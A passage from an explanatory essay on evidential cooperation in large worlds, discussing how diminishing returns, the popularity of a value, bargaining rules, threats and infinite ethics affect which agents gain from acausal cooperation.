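|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.6% | 9% |

The linear agents gain nothing, like the paperclip and staple monarchs. Among the others, agents whose returns diminish faster gain more, and they can be less sure that partners exist and still gain. With square-root returns, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability of meeting the other type. Stuart Armstrong, who first described this pattern, called it a "double decrease". Doubt about the other type lowers the expected value of its help, and it also leads the two types to agree to help each other less.

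Diminishing returns have this advantage because an agent gives up little when it does a small favour. The last unit of resources it spends on its own goals does little for them and could do much more for someone whose goals have received nothing.

These results count against the claim that linear values gain most, but they cover only one source of surplus. The model assumes that both types have the same resources and that no agent has a comparative advantage. Two linear agents can gain a lot if each lives in a region better suited to the other's goals, though more doubt about partners would reduce those gains too.

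Treutlein also assumes that all agents start with the same beliefs about how common each type is, and that there are many more agents than types. If almost every agent had its own values, no type would be common enough to provide much help. An agent's own actions in its region could then matter about as much as the help it could expect from any one type elsewhere.

### How common a value is

In another version of the square-root model, everyone agrees that three quarters of agents belong to a common type and one quarter to a rare type. The common type's utility rises from 0.75 to 0.92, and the rare type's from 0.25 to 0.39. The common type gains slightly more in absolute terms, but its utility increases by 23 percent, compared with 56 percent for the rare type.

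Treutlein gets these figures by giving each type influence in the bargain proportional to how common it is. If the types had equal influence, the common type would reach about 0.88 and the rare type about 0.48, nearly double what it had. So if utilitarians are a large share of those who cooperate, as the surveys of LessWrong users might suggest, they have less to gain in relative terms than people with equally broad but rare values.

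The bargaining rule determines whether a value's supporters count separately. In Treutlein's example, three players divide a surplus of 1, and two of them have the same utility function, so whatever one gets benefits the other too. The Nash bargaining solution gives two thirds to their common goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain, gives that goal only half. The pair would have done better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they had wanted different things. Treutlein considers this a reason to prefer the Nash solution.

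Oesterheld worries that people with common values may have no reason to join a compromise. If an agent knows that someone else with the same utility function has already joined, its values already have some weight, and joining may not benefit them further. He therefore suggests making a value's gains proportional to the resources its supporters contribute. One possible model is the Shapley value, which averages how much each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could join.

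Simple models give different answers about whether cooperation is more attractive to agents whose values are common. In the earlier example, agents who shared my values gave up 6 units each while everyone else contributed 1. I gained when a tenth of agents shared my values, but if a fifth did, I would lose 0.4 units per region.

The opposite happens if cooperators divide their help equally among all agents. Suppose that an agent can either keep 1 unit for its own values or produce 1.8 units to divide among everyone's values. Suppose also that its choice correlates half as strongly with agents who have other values as with those who share its own. If a fraction f share its values, cooperating gives those values

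1.8 × (f + (1 − f)/2)

times as much as keeping the unit. A value held by 1 percent of agents loses 9 percent, while one held by half of them gains 35 percent. Not all of the benefit to very common values comes from trade, however. If 60 percent of agents share a value, 1.08 of the 1.8 units go to that value anyway, so its holders would do better to divide their help even if nobody else's choice depended on theirs.

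An agent can also gain a lot while contributing little. In Treutlein's three-player game, each player has a utility of 3 without trade. The first two can produce a lot for the third, but the third can produce at most 0.5 for each of them. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. People with broad concerns and few resources might benefit as the third player does. But the first two players could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have a reason to leave the compromise. Treutlein also thinks a fair compromise shouldn't let some players gain a lot while contributing very little.

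How much a value gains also depends on whether its holders' choices are evidence about other agents' choices. Nguyen and Aldred consider a case in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, but not the other way round. They think Alice should help Charlie. If everyone follows the same rule, Bob helps Alice because her choice is evidence about his. A value can therefore be broad, unlimited and popular, and still gain nothing if its holders' choices aren't evidence about the choices of anyone who could help.

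Oesterheld rejects the possible objection to ECL that agents should serve only their own values because they can't know how common other values are. He replies that agents don't know how common their own values are either. People who grew up on a planet where everyone shared the same values might reasonably give little weight to any particular value other than their own. But humans disagree a lot, so any person's values are probably about as common on Earth as other values.

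### Threats

If an agent cares about suffering wherever it occurs, events anywhere can make the world worse by its values. This could make it vulnerable to threats, especially if its main concern is preventing harm.

Suppose two agents control 100 units of resources each. One uses each unit to make a paperclip, and the other uses each unit to prevent a unit of suffering. Both care about the total across their regions, and they have nothing to trade. But the paperclip maker could also use 10 of its units to create 200 units of suffering. If the parties treat this as what will happen without a deal, the fallback is 90 paperclips and 200 units of suffering.

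If the harm preventer moves k of her units to making paperclips, the outcome is 100 + k paperclips and k units of suffering. Compared with the fallback, the paperclip maker gains 10 + k and she gains 200 − k. The product of these gains is largest when k is 95. She therefore uses almost all her units to make paperclips and allows 95 units of suffering, although there would have been none if both had pursued only their own goals.

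She can't make a similar threat because she can't destroy paperclips in the other region and there were none in hers to begin with. The number of paperclips can't fall below zero, but there is no such limit on how bad things can get for someone who wants to prevent suffering. Utilitarians who value happiness are also vulnerable because they count suffering too. Someone who cared only about suffering in their own region would have nothing to fear from a threat to cause it in another.

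Views that give absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering are the most exposed to threats. Oesterheld notes that, under uncertainty, such priorities usually amount to ignoring less important values altogether. A credible threat could therefore make people with these views give up everything else they care about.

Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in ECL. He also points out that a threat works only if the threatener can commit to carrying it out even when doing so leaves it worse off, and that rational agents could reasonably refuse to give in. However, consistency alone doesn't rule out compromises based on threats. Treutlein proves that such a compromise can be a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about how everyone's choices are correlated under which nobody expects to do better by choosing differently.

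Correlation provides some protection against threats, because an agent that makes them gets evidence that similar agents are making threats against its own values. That is a good reason to stop if those values include preventing harm. It may not deter the paperclip maker, because nobody can do much worse to it than make no paperclips.

It can also be unclear what counts as a threat. Nguyen and Aldred imagine an agent that can do someone a $1 favour at no cost to itself. The recipient might see the favour as the agent's default behaviour, while the agent might see it as cooperation. If the agent withholds the favour, the recipient may see this as a punishment. The threat in the paperclip example is much clearer because the paperclip maker gives up some of what it wants in order to do harm.

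### Infinite worlds

The universe may be infinite, and if it contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, nothing anyone does can change either total. Nguyen and Aldred attribute this problem to Bostrom's work on infinite ethics and show how it affects ECL. Suppose you have infinitely many copies who all choose as you do. Their total gain is infinite whether each gets $10 by cooperating or $1 by defecting, and standard arithmetic for infinite quantities treats the two totals as equal. Cooperating would then be no better than defecting.

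People with parochial values avoid this problem because they care only about a finite region. Someone who wants a proof of a theorem to exist somewhere is also unaffected, since an infinite universe would almost certainly contain one. The problem is worst for people who add up what is good everywhere, so it is hardest to show any gain for the values that supposedly benefit most.

Nguyen and Aldred describe three kinds of solution. The first compares totals within an expanding part of the universe. Once that part contains N copies, giving each copy $2 is better by N dollars, and the difference keeps growing. The second, Bostrom's "hyperreal" approach, uses a number system with infinite numbers of different sizes, in which doubling an infinite amount makes it larger. The third discounts some parts of the universe so that the total is finite.

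UDASSA, a version of the discounting approach, gives an observer less weight the longer the computer program needed to pick them out is. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, which is arbitrary. Holden Karnofsky, whom Nguyen and Aldred quote, calls UDASSA "pretty unappealing" but still considers it the best candidate for a simple utilitarian system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that solutions to infinite ethics generally leave many choices undecided, depend on arbitrary details, or conflict with principles such as helping infinitely many people when it harms nobody.

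If these approaches work, they preserve relative gains better than absolute ones. If there are infinitely many regions, the total amount of L's good is infinite with or without trade. But in the reserve example, the average amount per region still rises by 10%, and the share of regions with a reserve rises tenfold. The satiable value therefore still has the larger relative gain.

Discounting can also change who gains from a consensus good, even among owners whose values have the same form. Suppose that regions have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and that every owner values the consensus good a thousandth as much as copies of themselves. An owner in the first region already has half of the total weight, so they would lose nearly everything they value if everyone moved to the consensus good. An owner in the twentieth region has only about a millionth of the total weight,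 so the same move would give them about a thousand times as much value as they have now.

Nguyen and Aldred say that infinite ethics is a problem for everyone, not especially for ECL. Oesterheld also expects a solution to preserve most conclusions from the finite case. Both may be right about the case for cooperating, but the comparison between values is less robust because it depends on how a solution weights different regions. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that one of Bostrom's proposals, the "causal approach", would be a particular problem for ECL. If only an act's causal effects count, then what an agent's choice indicates about others doesn't count, and none of these values gives the agent a reason to trade.
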